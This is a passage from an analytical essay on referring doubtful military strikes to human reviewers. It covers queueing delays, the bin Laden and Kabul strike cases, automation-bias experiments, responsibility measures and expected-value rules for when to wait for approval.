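The formula assumes one reviewer who never leaves and takes cases in the order they arrive. It also assumes that referrals come at random and independently, that review times vary widely, with many short ones and a few very long ones, and that nobody withdraws a case. Its results are long-run averages. Several of these assumptions are doubtful in war. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the wait before review would halve, and at 1.8 referrals a minute the average total time would fall from 5 minutes to 2 minutes 45 seconds. But an offensive produces doubtful strikes in bursts, which makes queues longer than the formula predicts. A real crew would also withdraw its case once the target had gone, which would shorten the queue by removing the cases that were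 not reviewed in time.

Even if these objections are right, a few more referrals still cause much longer waits when a reviewer is already busy most of the time. Going from 1.5 to 1.8 referrals a minute, an increase of a fifth, more than doubles the time to an answer.

Adding a second reviewer to a single queue of 1.8 referrals a minute cuts the average time per referral from 5 minutes to about 38 seconds, only 8 of which are waiting. But each reviewer is then idle more than half the time. An armed force that wants quick answers has to pay trained people for that idle time, and in a long war a commander will be tempted to give them other work.

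Alternatively, the single reviewer could work faster. Cutting the average review from 30 seconds to 20 reduces the average time to an answer from 5 minutes to 50 seconds. Because this saves each crew more than four minutes on average, the pressure to review faster will be strong whether or not the reviewer still decides well at that speed. Putting urgent cases first can get some crews an answer before their short windows close, but because it adds no capacity, other crews wait longer, and their targets may then become urgent too.

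### How much one operator can handle

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested how 42 US Navy personnel coped with this kind of load in a simulation of cruise missiles already in flight. Each person monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirected them to urgent targets that appeared during the session, while also doing secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of the situation.

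Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance falls significantly when an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of the time. In the queue calculation, a reviewer who receives 1.5 referrals a minute is busy 75 percent of the time, and the average answer takes two minutes. By Cummings and Guerlain's measure, the quality of the work would begin to suffer at about that load, so a force can't treat a nearly full schedule as efficient. The comparison is rough because the participants were matching missiles to targets and didn't have to decide whether civilian deaths were excessive, which could take longer and tire people sooner.

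In a later study, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) simulated one operator in charge of several drones and measured how long each drone waited for attention. A drone waits while the operator turns to it and works out its situation, while the operator deals with other drones, and while it needs help but the operator hasn't noticed. Including these waits lowered the estimate of how many drones one person could control by up to 67 percent, and failure to notice was the largest cause. Even in a highly automated arrangement, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the estimate fell by 36 percent.

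Such unnoticed problems add another delay before the seven in the sum, from when someone could first have had a doubt to when someone does. The bus, for example, may have been visible at the edge of the screen for ten seconds before anyone thought to ask about it. Timing the referral from when the operator sends it leaves this delay out.

### Cruise missiles and bin Laden, 1998–99

The 9/11 Commission recorded three occasions on which the US government considered firing cruise missiles at bin Laden but did not. Each was a referral to the highest level, and each time officials were unsure both where he was and who else would die.

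On 18 December 1998 the CIA reported that bin Laden might be travelling to Kandahar. Ships with Tomahawk missiles were waiting in the Arabian Sea and could fire within a few hours of receiving target data. Two days later, intelligence indicated that he would spend the night in a house at the governor's residence. Gary Schroen, a CIA officer in the field, advised, "Hit him tonight—we may not get another chance." The president's senior security advisers held an urgent teleconference.

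Officials disagreed about how many people the strike would harm. General Anthony Zinni, the head of Central Command, predicted well over 200 bystanders killed or wounded and worried about a nearby mosque. A senior intelligence officer on the Joint Staff apparently estimated half as many and no damage to the mosque. The advisers decided not to recommend a strike. One of them, the CIA director George Tenet, remembered doubts about the source and concern for the mosque. But the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit remembered Tenet saying that the military was worried because a few hours had passed since the last sighting, and that this persuaded everyone the chance of failure was too great.

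If that memory is right, the age of the sighting mattered a lot because further delays would have added to it. The advisers had to allow for their own discussion, the time the ships might need to fire and the missiles' flight inland. If they had agreed to strike, they would still have had to refer the decision to the president, who had to give the order. Even if everyone had approved instantly, the missiles could have hit a room that nobody had checked for most of the night. According to later intelligence, bin Laden left unexpectedly before a strike would have hit. The Joint Staff's deputy director for operations knew this when he spoke to the Commission and still thought the United States should have fired.

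The outcome supports the advisers' caution about the timing, but nobody ever tested their casualty estimates. The outcome also suggests that a quicker meeting would have changed little. The ships' preparation and the age of the sighting took up much of the available time, and a faster decision could not have shortened either.

In February 1999 there was more time. Bin Laden was reportedly staying in the desert south of Kandahar, near a hunting camp used by visitors from the United Arab Emirates. The military began preparing on 8 February, and by the 10th it expected to be ready to strike the next morning. Afghan informants thought he would be at the camp until at least midmorning on the 11th. The military did not strike, and by the 12th he had apparently moved on.

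Three or four days were enough to prepare missiles and consult the people in charge, but not to remove the doubt. Officials feared killing an Emirati prince. Nobody could locate bin Laden's quarters precisely, and the informants expected to find him at the larger camp, where he went to visit the Emiratis. Waiting can help when a bus is passing the target, because the bus will drive on. Here the target went to the camp to see the people whom the strike might wrongly kill, so choosing a different hour would not have helped much.

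The Commission thought the best opportunity to strike bin Laden was probably in Kandahar in May 1999. Detailed reports came in over five days and nights, and the missiles were ready. The head of the bin Laden unit complained of passing up three chances in 36 hours. Tenet later recalled that the intelligence came from a single uncorroborated source and that a strike would have put bystanders at risk. A military officer recalled hearing that Tenet had put the chance that the intelligence was correct at 50-50. The Commission also noted that the United States had just bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of faulty intelligence, which may have made officials more cautious.

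Time pressure cannot explain that decision. Officials could have asked for more reports between opportunities, and the working-level officers thought the reports they had were as good as such intelligence ever gets. The reviewers disagreed with them about how much certainty a strike needed. More time helps when someone can use it to learn more, but by then the disagreement was mainly about whether to accept a known risk.

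### The Kabul strike, 29 August 2021

A US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Afghanistan. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians, and intelligence indicated that the next attack would involve a white Corolla.

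General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed Central Command, gave the timeline at a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). The car arrived at a suspected Islamic State compound at 8:52 a.m. Drones followed it around the city for about eight hours as men got in and out and loaded what analysts took for explosives. At 4:51 p.m. it backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and the missile hit it at 4:53.

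McKenzie stressed that this "was not a rushed strike", but later in the same briefing he said that his forces had been under "extreme time pressure". Both can be true. The team had eight hours to work out whether the car was a threat, and got it wrong. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization and had loaded water containers. But nobody could check who was in the courtyard until the car drove into it, and the missile hit two minutes later. Those two minutes had to cover checking the courtyard, any final approval, and the missile's flight.

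Trees and an overhang also blocked part of the view, according to the Central Command investigation, which Krebs analyses. The team reported two men, one in the car and one beside it. When analysts reviewed the video after reports of civilian deaths, they found partly hidden figures moving briefly in the compound. One analyst had noticed movement from the house before the missile hit but told investigators that he "did not have time to react". JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that the Air Force inspector general, who led a further inquiry, listed the failure to notice a child just before the strike among the errors.

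Just after the launch, the CIA warned that civilians were probably in the area and that children might be inside the car, three sources told Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand (*CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*). The missile hit seconds later. A New York Times report, which Common Dreams quotes, confirmed that a CIA drone had observed children moments before impact. Military analysts reported within minutes of the strike that it might have killed civilians, and within three hours they had concluded that at least three children were dead.

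The delay that mattered most at the end was in noticing the children and getting that information from one organization's screen to the people about to fire, rather than in a slow review. A formal referral a minute earlier might not have helped if the reviewer had looked at the same obstructed video. A one-minute pause after the car parked, with every agency watching the courtyard asked to report, might have brought in the CIA's warning before the launch, though the people firing would still have had to believe it.

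It is also unclear how far up the chain of command the decision went. McKenzie said that the commander of the strike cell had the authority to engage. Janes reports that the cell was in Qatar and, citing the inspector general's account, that General Chris Donahue, the ground force commander at Kabul airport, approved the launch. Both accounts may be right if the cell's commander had the authority and Donahue also approved. The briefing gives no time for either decision, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the two minutes was spent deliberating.

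The team may have had more than two minutes. McKenzie said they feared the car could reach the airport boundary in a matter of moments. At 50 kilometres per hour, three kilometres takes about three and a half minutes, and the car was standing in a courtyard with the gate shut. The team could have waited for it to start again and still had some time to fire. Waiting had a real drawback, since they would have had to hit a moving car in city streets. McKenzie said they fired while the car was stationary to reduce the risk to civilians, but this also meant firing the missile into a family's courtyard.

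There was also evidence that the team had much more time. Krebs writes that after the approval, a new intelligence report indicated that the target would put off the attack until the following day. The team did not want to lose sight of the car, so they went ahead on the existing approval. If the report was credible, the deadline was hours away rather than minutes, and the threat behind the approval was no longer imminent.

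## Whether the human reviewer decides better

Human judgment can fail even after hours of watching, as the Kabul strike showed. A referral reduces wrongful strikes only if the reviewer makes fewer or less serious mistakes than the machine or the junior operator would have on the same cases. The referred cases are the hard ones, because the easy ones go ahead without a referral.

Human reviewers who are less accurate than the software overall can still reduce mistakes if they are more accurate on the cases it refers to them. Suppose that software classifies 1,000 vehicles and gets 950 right, while reviewers would get 900 right. The software refers the 100 vehicles it is least sure about, which include 40 of its 50 mistakes. Total mistakes fall from 50 to 35 if the reviewers get 75 of those 100 right, but rise to 55 if they get only 55 right. Reviewers who are right 90 percent of the time overall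 could produce either result, depending on whether the images that confuse the software also confuse people.

The closest experiments measure only what people do after an adviser comments on their first answer. This matters for referral because a case usually reaches the reviewer with a recommendation from the software or the crew.

### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked 135 students to play the operator of an armed drone at 12 sites. At each site, the student saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. After a robot agreed or disagreed, the student answered again and then decided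 whether to fire a missile.

The robot disagreed with the students half the time, whether or not they were right. It had told them that it could be wrong and that the final decisions were theirs. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

When the robot disagreed with the students, they changed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent on their first answers to 53.8 percent, little better than chance. In a second experiment, 423 American adults did the task online. They changed their answer in 67.3 percent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. Accuracy fell this much because the objections were random and the participants' first answers were usually right, so most of the objections were wrong, about 65 percent of them in the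 second experiment.

Participants also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement meant nothing. A commander who hears that the software and the reviewer both identified a target may think these are two independent opinions, even though the reviewer's confidence came partly from the software.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box. Participants were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues think people in real situations might likewise resist bad advice to harm more than bad advice to refrain. If so, some of the errors would be failures to strike enemies rather than civilian deaths.

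These figures are not estimates for a real targeting cell. Armed forces would not knowingly buy software that guesses, and the participants were neither trained analysts nor accountable for anyone's death. The task also tested memory, and looking harder at the photograph could not help because nothing in it showed who was there. A real reviewer can often check the road again. The experiment best fits a reviewer who has only the same ambiguous image as the machine. People in that position may defer to an adviser without knowing anything about its record.

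### Friendly and enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task in which people could usually check the advice. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

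Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This is much lower than in the robot experiments, but the figures are not comparable because the total here includes rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. Participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, which is a concern for referral because it sends people the hard cases. The harder rounds combined tighter time limits with worse views of the aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

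Among people given AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But half the advice was meant to be right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

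Earlier research, including a 2004 paper by Cummings on time-critical decision support, often involved pilots, small samples or automation without AI, and military samples were scarce. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin therefore gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

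The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0 percent. In rounds where the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

The cadets resisted bad advice better than the civilians, but the comparison can't show that military training was the reason. They took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, when AI had become much more familiar. They were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct during practice against the civilians' 52 percent. The cadets had not yet served as officers, and no one was waiting for them to approve a strike.

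Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. But this figure cannot show how often a reviewer would dismiss a correct warning about a bus, because it seems to count some agreement as rejection. The paper describes the 516 rounds it analyzes as ones in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer. However, the 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, and about 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 520 rounds, so the analysis seems to include nearly every round with advice. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the software agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice.

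People have died both when operators trusted automation too much and when they trusted it too little. In 2003, errors in the Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an organization that defaulted to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

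### Advice on whose lives to risk

Judgments about excessive harm have no right answer, unlike identification tasks. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) examines a decision closer to such a judgment. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre, where an assistant helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21. Each cadet then faced an imaginary war with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians and losing all the soldiers, with 6 million deaths, to saving all the soldiers and losing all the civilians, with 4 million deaths.

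After the cadets had chosen, their assistant advised them to minimize total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their choice. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, with 20 of 41 cadets changing after the robot's advice and 10 of 21 after the human's. The cadets then received the opposite advice, to minimize civilian deaths. Of the 30 who had changed, 28 changed again, and 16 ended with their original choice.

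Each recommendation told the cadets which consideration to put first but gave them no new facts. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds merely because someone asked them again. Even so, if a commander's ruling depends on which consideration the staff mentioned last, it is a weak check on whether the expected deaths are excessive. Removing the software would not solve this, because the human adviser had much the same effect. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting the competing values together, which a force could do by including both the military advantage and the expected civilian harm in every referral.

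The experiment is also relevant to the fear that reviewers favour their own side's troops. The cadets' median first choice was to sacrifice most of the soldiers and save most of the civilians, so they showed no general preference for soldiers. But the soldiers were imaginary and belonged to no named country. A commander whose own battalion is under fire from the tank next to the houses may weigh the soldiers' lives differently.

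### How much the reviewer contributes

A reviewer can have the final say and still make almost no difference to the decision. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes measuring the human's contribution by how much uncertainty about the final decision remains once we know what the machine recommended, with no remaining uncertainty meaning no contribution.

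The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If X is the reviewer's decision and Y is the machine's classification, the human share of responsibility is

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the decision before we know the classification, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. The result ranges from 0 to 1.

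Suppose that software sends an officer a stream of vehicles and recommends firing on half of them. No strike can go ahead without the officer's approval. The officer overrules one recommendation in 500, equally often in either direction. Before we know the recommendation, the decision is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(X) is 1 bit. Afterwards, the uncertainty is

−0.002 × log₂ 0.002 − 0.998 × log₂ 0.998 ≈ 0.021 bits

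The officer's share is 0.021 divided by 1, or about 2 percent, even though the officer formally approved every strike.

An officer like this may be careless, but a careful officer could have an even lower share. Suppose the area contains equal numbers of armoured vehicles and buses. The software identifies 95 percent of each correctly, the officer alone identifies 70 percent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Of 200 vehicles that the software calls armoured, 190 are armoured and 10 are buses. The officer recognizes 7 of the buses but also mistakes 57 of the armoured vehicles for buses, so the software is right in 57 of their 64 disagreements. An officer who wanted to be right as often as possible would approve all 200 strikes and, by the same reasoning, hold fire on everything the software called a bus, so the officer's share would be zero.

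However, hitting a bus is worse than letting an armoured vehicle go. The earlier example of a referral threshold used invented losses of 100 for the first mistake and 10 for the second. With those losses, the officer does better to stop every strike on what looks like a bus.

| Officer's rule for the 200 vehicles | Buses hit | Armoured vehicles let go | Mistakes | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
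| Approve every strike | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Stop if it looks like a bus | 3 | 57 | 60 | 870 |

The second rule produces six times as many mistakes but avoids hitting seven buses and has the lower total loss. It also raises the officer's share of responsibility from zero to about 49 percent. Whether this reviewer improves on the machine depends on how large a loss hitting a bus counts as. If it counted as only 50, approving every strike would be better.

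The measure records how much officers influence decisions, whether for better or worse. An officer who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100 percent. A force that used the measure as a target could encourage officers to overrule the software without good reason, so it would also need to check how often the officers' decisions were right.

Douer and Meyer calculated the human share for a range of abilities, assuming that the reviewer and the machine's designers put the same value on each outcome. The share fell below 20 percent once the machine was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from non-targets, and was close to zero when the machine was three times as good. When the two were equally good, the share was 40 to 60 percent if both were accurate and 60 to 80 percent if both were poor.

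Referral should score better on this measure than human approval of every strike, because the referred cases are the ones that are hard for the machine. But if they are equally hard for the reviewer, the human share will be high and the decisions will still be bad, so a high share does not show that the reviewer prevented any wrongful strikes.

The calculation also optimistically assumes that the reviewer is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the machine is and has information that the machine lacks. It leaves out time, so it treats a reviewer who must approve each strike the same as one who can only stop it. In practice, a reviewer with five seconds might approve a strike that they would have stopped if they had a minute to look. Douer and Meyer leave time pressure to future work. Even without time pressure, as they warn, a rule that requires a human decision can make someone answerable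 for deaths that they had little chance of preventing.

### Where people see more, and where they go wrong

The case for a human reviewer rests largely on a person's ability to understand context. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller describe women cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where enemy forces have attacked before. An attacker has to recognize that the women are wearing ordinary clothes, cutting grass rather than digging a fighting position, and holding sickles, not rifles. A reviewer who knows the district may also know that people cut grass there at that time of year.

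The roboticist Noel Sharkey argued that machines might recognize a human being but could tell little else about them, and could not tell whether a fighter was wounded or had surrendered. He thought better sensors would not be enough, because machines lack common-sense reasoning and the law has no definition of a civilian that programmers can turn into code. The International Committee of the Red Cross also argues that protecting civilians and fighters who are wounded or surrendering requires judging their conduct and intentions. A man walking towards soldiers with his hands half raised may be surrendering, and a person can consider other explanations for the gesture.

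Trabucco and Heller reply that such arguments compare machines with an idealized soldier. They write that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. People also mistake their own side for the enemy. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 24 percent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 US tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost.

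These figures show that misidentification is a serious problem, but they do not give an error rate for human reviewers. The Afghan figure is a share of casualties, and calculating an error rate would also require the number of correct identifications. The share also does not separate strikes that a superior had reviewed from those that nobody had. The Gulf War percentages depend on how many losses the enemy inflicted, so friendly fire accounts for a larger share when the enemy is weak. None of these numbers shows what software would have done with the same targets. Trabucco and Heller say that nobody has systematically compared humans and machines on compliance with the law, and they call for that research.

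The psychology they cite helps explain how the mistakes happen. Lack of sleep slows reactions and makes people less alert to what they see. Time pressure overloads them with information. The threat of harm narrows their attention and makes them more likely to act without checking the consequences. People identify targets less accurately when they have a second task, and a tank gunner has to find targets, operate the gun and listen to the commander at once. Soldiers who expect to meet the enemy tend to notice the features of an unknown vehicle that fit this expectation. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to think others were holding guns.

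Some of these causes are weaker for a reviewer at headquarters, who is not hot, under fire or holding a rifle. This is a reason to refer a strike to someone away from the soldiers in danger. But a distant reviewer can still be tired or have expectations about what the video will show. In the Kabul strike, the analysts were watching from a safe place, but they were looking for a white Corolla because of intelligence they had received. A reviewer who receives the same warning and the same video is likely to form the same expectation.

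### Improving the review

A common proposal is to have the reviewer judge the case before seeing the machine's recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. But their own participants had also committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and they changed it most of the time when the robot disagreed. Judging the case first evidently does not ensure that the reviewer's final decision is independent.

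The clearer benefit of having reviewers judge first is that it records disagreement. If a reviewer says "bus" but switches to "armoured vehicle" after seeing the software's verdict, the system could require another look at the road or a second reviewer before anyone fires. If the reviewer sees the verdict first, the doubt may never appear. None of these experiments tested such a rule.

An independent first judgment also takes time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that people under time pressure decided significantly faster when they saw the AI's advice at the start than when they saw it after making an initial decision. Time pressure also marginally increased overreliance on the later advice, though according to the paper this probably depends on how the available time was divided. For the fleeing car, the extra step could use up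 the few remaining seconds. A crew that had tracked the car all morning could avoid this by recording its own view of the passengers before the software produced an assessment.

The reviewer also needs information that the machine lacked. In the calculation with 200 vehicles, the officer was useful only because their mistakes were independent of the software's. If both rely on the same blurred frame, the same shadow may cause both to make the same mistake, and the officer's agreement will be much weaker evidence than it appears. Douer and Meyer conclude that people have significant responsibility only when they supplement or exceed the machine's abilities, for instance by having a separate source of information. A referral should therefore give the reviewer new information, such as a report from someone on the ground.

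Displaying the machine's uncertainty might help the reviewer decide how much weight to give its advice, but the evidence is indirect. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. Comparable civilians changed theirs almost equally often in both cases. These descriptions covered the adviser in general, whereas a reviewer needs to know how doubtful a particular strike is. A vague warning may do little, since people trusted the robot despite its warning that it was fallible. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which requiring explanations increased misplaced trust, while designs that made people verify the output worked better. A prompt such as "Check whether this vehicle has side windows" might therefore help more than a long account of how the software reached 94 percent.

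Referring only doubtful strikes to a human could lead to less automation bias than having an officer approve every strike. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who approves every strike may see hundreds of good recommendations before a bad one, while a reviewer who receives only doubtful cases sees the machine fail more often and may stay more alert. But this works only if the reviewer later learns which recommendations were wrong, and that may take weeks.

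Training is the remaining measure. The West Point results are encouraging, but they come from young people who had years of military education and already knew more than most about AI. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve reflects learning, a short introductory course could move beginners to the level of knowledge at which people rely on AI most. This is only a possibility, because their survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. A force could test it by giving reviewers recorded cases with known outcomes, including some with wrong recommendations, before and after training. The same test would show whether its reviewers make fewer mistakes than its software on the cases the software would refer.

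## When waiting for an answer is worth the risk

A force can test its reviewers on recorded cases to learn how often they approve justified strikes and how often they approve wrongful ones. It can use its message logs to find how often answers arrive before the engagement window closes. An operator can then use these rates, along with how uncertain a particular strike is, to work out whether asking a reviewer is better than firing or holding fire.

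### Doubt, delay and error in one rule

Let p be the chance that the strike is justified, meaning that the target is lawful and the civilian harm is not excessive. A justified strike is worth B, a wrongful one costs C, and holding fire counts as zero. Striking now is worth

pB − (1 − p)C

If the operator refers the strike instead, the answer arrives in time with probability q. The reviewer approves a share s of justified strikes and a share f of wrongful ones. If no answer comes in time, the system takes its default action, which is worth D. Referral is then worth

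q[psB − (1 − p)fC] + (1 − q)D

Chow's rule puts a fixed price on asking. Here the price comes from late answers and from the reviewer's own mistakes.

In an invented example, a justified strike does B = 1 unit of good and a wrongful one does C = 10 units of harm. The crew is 80 percent sure of its target, and the reviewer approves 90 percent of justified strikes and 10 percent of wrongful ones. Striking now is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the crew should not fire on its own judgment. If the answer always arrives in time, referring the strike is worth 0.72 − 0.2 = 0.52, so referral is better than either firing or holding.

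That result holds only if the reviewer stops most wrongful strikes. If f rises above 0.36, referral becomes worse than holding fire. If the reviewer approves everything, a timely referral is worth −1.2, the same as firing at once. The experiments with the guessing robot don't give a value for f, but they make one as high as 0.36 seem more plausible.

The default matters as soon as some answers are late. The table assumes that half of them are.

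| Chance that the strike is justified | Strike now | Referral, always answered | Half late, default is to hold | Half late, default is to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.5 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −2.28 |
| 80% | −1.2 | 0.52 | 0.26 | −0.34 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

At 80 percent, firing when an answer is late turns a useful referral into a harmful one, even though the reviewer is just as good. If the crew holds fire instead, late answers reduce the referral's benefit but can't make it harmful. At 95 percent, firing is the better default, because the crew would be right to fire even if it could not ask anyone. A referral that defaults to holding is then slightly worse than firing at once.

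The crew following the enemy commander's car is in this situation. At 95 percent certainty, asking, and holding fire if no answer arrives in time, is better than firing immediately only if at least 56 percent of answers arrive in time. By the earlier queueing estimate, a reviewer who receives one referral a minute answers 44 percent of them within the 35 seconds available, so on these numbers the crew should fire without asking. A second reviewer at headquarters would raise the share to about 66 percent, which would make asking the better choice.

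The rule assumes that answers are equally likely to be late in all cases. In practice, a reviewer probably takes longer when something is wrong. Suppose that timely answers come for 55 percent of justified strikes but only 30 percent of wrongful ones. At 80 percent certainty, half of all answers are still late. But a default of firing is now worth −0.70 instead of −0.34, because wrongful strikes make up a larger share of the unanswered cases. A default of holding improves from 0.26 to 0.34 for the same reason.

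### When civilians arrive after the approval

The calculation so far assumes that a correct approval stays correct. Let u be the chance that civilians enter the blast radius unseen after the reviewer has approved. An approved strike that was justified when the reviewer saw it is then worth (1 − u)B − uC. With u at 5 percent and every answer on time, the value of referral falls from 0.52 to 0.124. It reaches zero when u is about 6.6 percent, so even a small chance of civilians arriving after approval can cancel the whole benefit of a good reviewer. An immediate strike carries some of this risk too, because civilians can enter the blast radius while the missile is in flight.

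How u grows with time depends on what the civilians are doing. The bus in the earlier example spends less than nine seconds within the blast radius. If such a vehicle passes once every ten minutes on average, the chance that one is there at a random moment is about 1.4 percent, and a longer wait does not raise it further. Referral would still be worth about 0.41. But people who come home to a courtyard stay there. If they arrive at random at the same average rate, u passes 6.6 percent when the picture is 41 seconds old. If the flight takes 25 of those seconds, 16 remain for the referral.

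Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, found both patterns in software. They studied programs that adjust a running computer system, such as a sensor network, after a checker has approved each change. They rechecked each proposed change, unaltered, against the system's later recorded state. In one simulator, the correct verdict had changed in 16.5 percent of cases after one time step and in 32.7 percent after eight. In another, it had changed in nearly half of cases after one step, and more delay made little difference. A designer facing the second pattern gains almost nothing by speeding up the approval and has to recheck the change just before acting.

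Their remedy gives each approval an expiry time. To calculate it, the program divides the system's distance from the limit beyond which the change would be unacceptable by how fast the system has recently been moving. The earlier example used the same calculation to find that the bus would reach the blast radius in 31 seconds. If the approval is older than its expiry time, the program discards it and falls back on a safe action. The program counts an approval's age from when the sensors recorded the picture, not from when the checker said yes.

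With a delay of eight steps, between 3.4 and 24.7 percent of correct approvals had become wrong by the time they were used, depending on the simulator. Expiry times cut this to between 0 and 1.8 percent. Part of the gain could come from blocking more changes, including good ones, though average performance did not suffer in the one simulator where Shraga and colleagues examined that trade-off in detail. The test also assumed that the original verdict was right, and the method predicts only movement it can measure. If a bus turned out of a side street without warning, an expiry time calculated from the empty road would be too long.

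### When holding fire costs lives

Counting a held strike as zero makes sense when the target will do no harm in the next few minutes, but not in missile defence. An operator who holds fire against a real missile may lose a ship or a barracks, and one who fires because of a misread radar track may shoot down a friendly aircraft or an airliner.

Let L be the loss from not firing at a real threat. Holding fire is now worth −pL, and a reviewer who refuses a justified shot also incurs L. A timely referral is worth

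p[sB − (1 − s)L] − (1 − p)fC

If L is 20 and the other values stay the same, holding fire is worth −16 and firing at once is worth −1.2. A timely referral is worth −1.08, barely better than firing at once, because the reviewer wrongly refuses one real threat in ten. If half the answers are late, referral is worth −1.14 when the system fires by default and −8.54 when it holds by default. A system that holds until it gets an answer would do better than one that fires at once only if more than 99 percent of answers came in time.

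With these values, firing becomes the better default once L exceeds 1.5. Above 21.5, referral is worse than firing even if the reviewer answers instantly, because the reviewer's wrong refusals do more harm than catching mistakes prevents. These thresholds depend heavily on the operator being 80 percent sure. If the track has only a 30 percent chance of being a missile, firing is worth −6.7, holding −6 and a timely referral about −1. A fast reviewer is most useful in such cases, where firing and holding without review are both bad options. If the track might be an airliner full of people, a penalty of 10 for a wrongful shot is surely too low compared with a loss of 20 for a missed missile.

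The same reasoning can enter ordinary targeting unnoticed. When staff say an enemy commander is about to order an attack, they are claiming a large L, which favours firing by default. In Kabul, the supposed threat of an imminent car bomb favoured firing in the same way, but it was not real. The chance that the danger is real and immediate therefore needs as much scrutiny as the target's identity.

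### Ask, wait, then act or buy time

A system can ask a human, wait for a set time, take the decision back, or do something that postpones the deadline. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, called a plan made of such steps a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H(5)A means that the program gives the human five minutes and then decides for itself. D is an action that postpones the deadline but has some disadvantage, so HDHA means that the program asks, postpones the deadline, asks again, and then decides for itself.

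They compared strategies by expected value. For asking a person and acting alone at time T if no answer has come, the value is

∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

P(t) describes how likely an answer is at each moment, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the program's decisions, and W is the accumulated loss from waiting. If waiting causes no loss before the deadline and decision quality stays constant, the expression reduces to the rule above, where q is the chance of an answer by T and D is the program's own decision.

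The program should take back control when the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of the human's better judgment. If that loss doesn't grow faster over time and the chance of an answer stays the same from minute to minute, the program should leave the decision with the human indefinitely. A fleeing car is different because almost all the loss occurs when it reaches cover.

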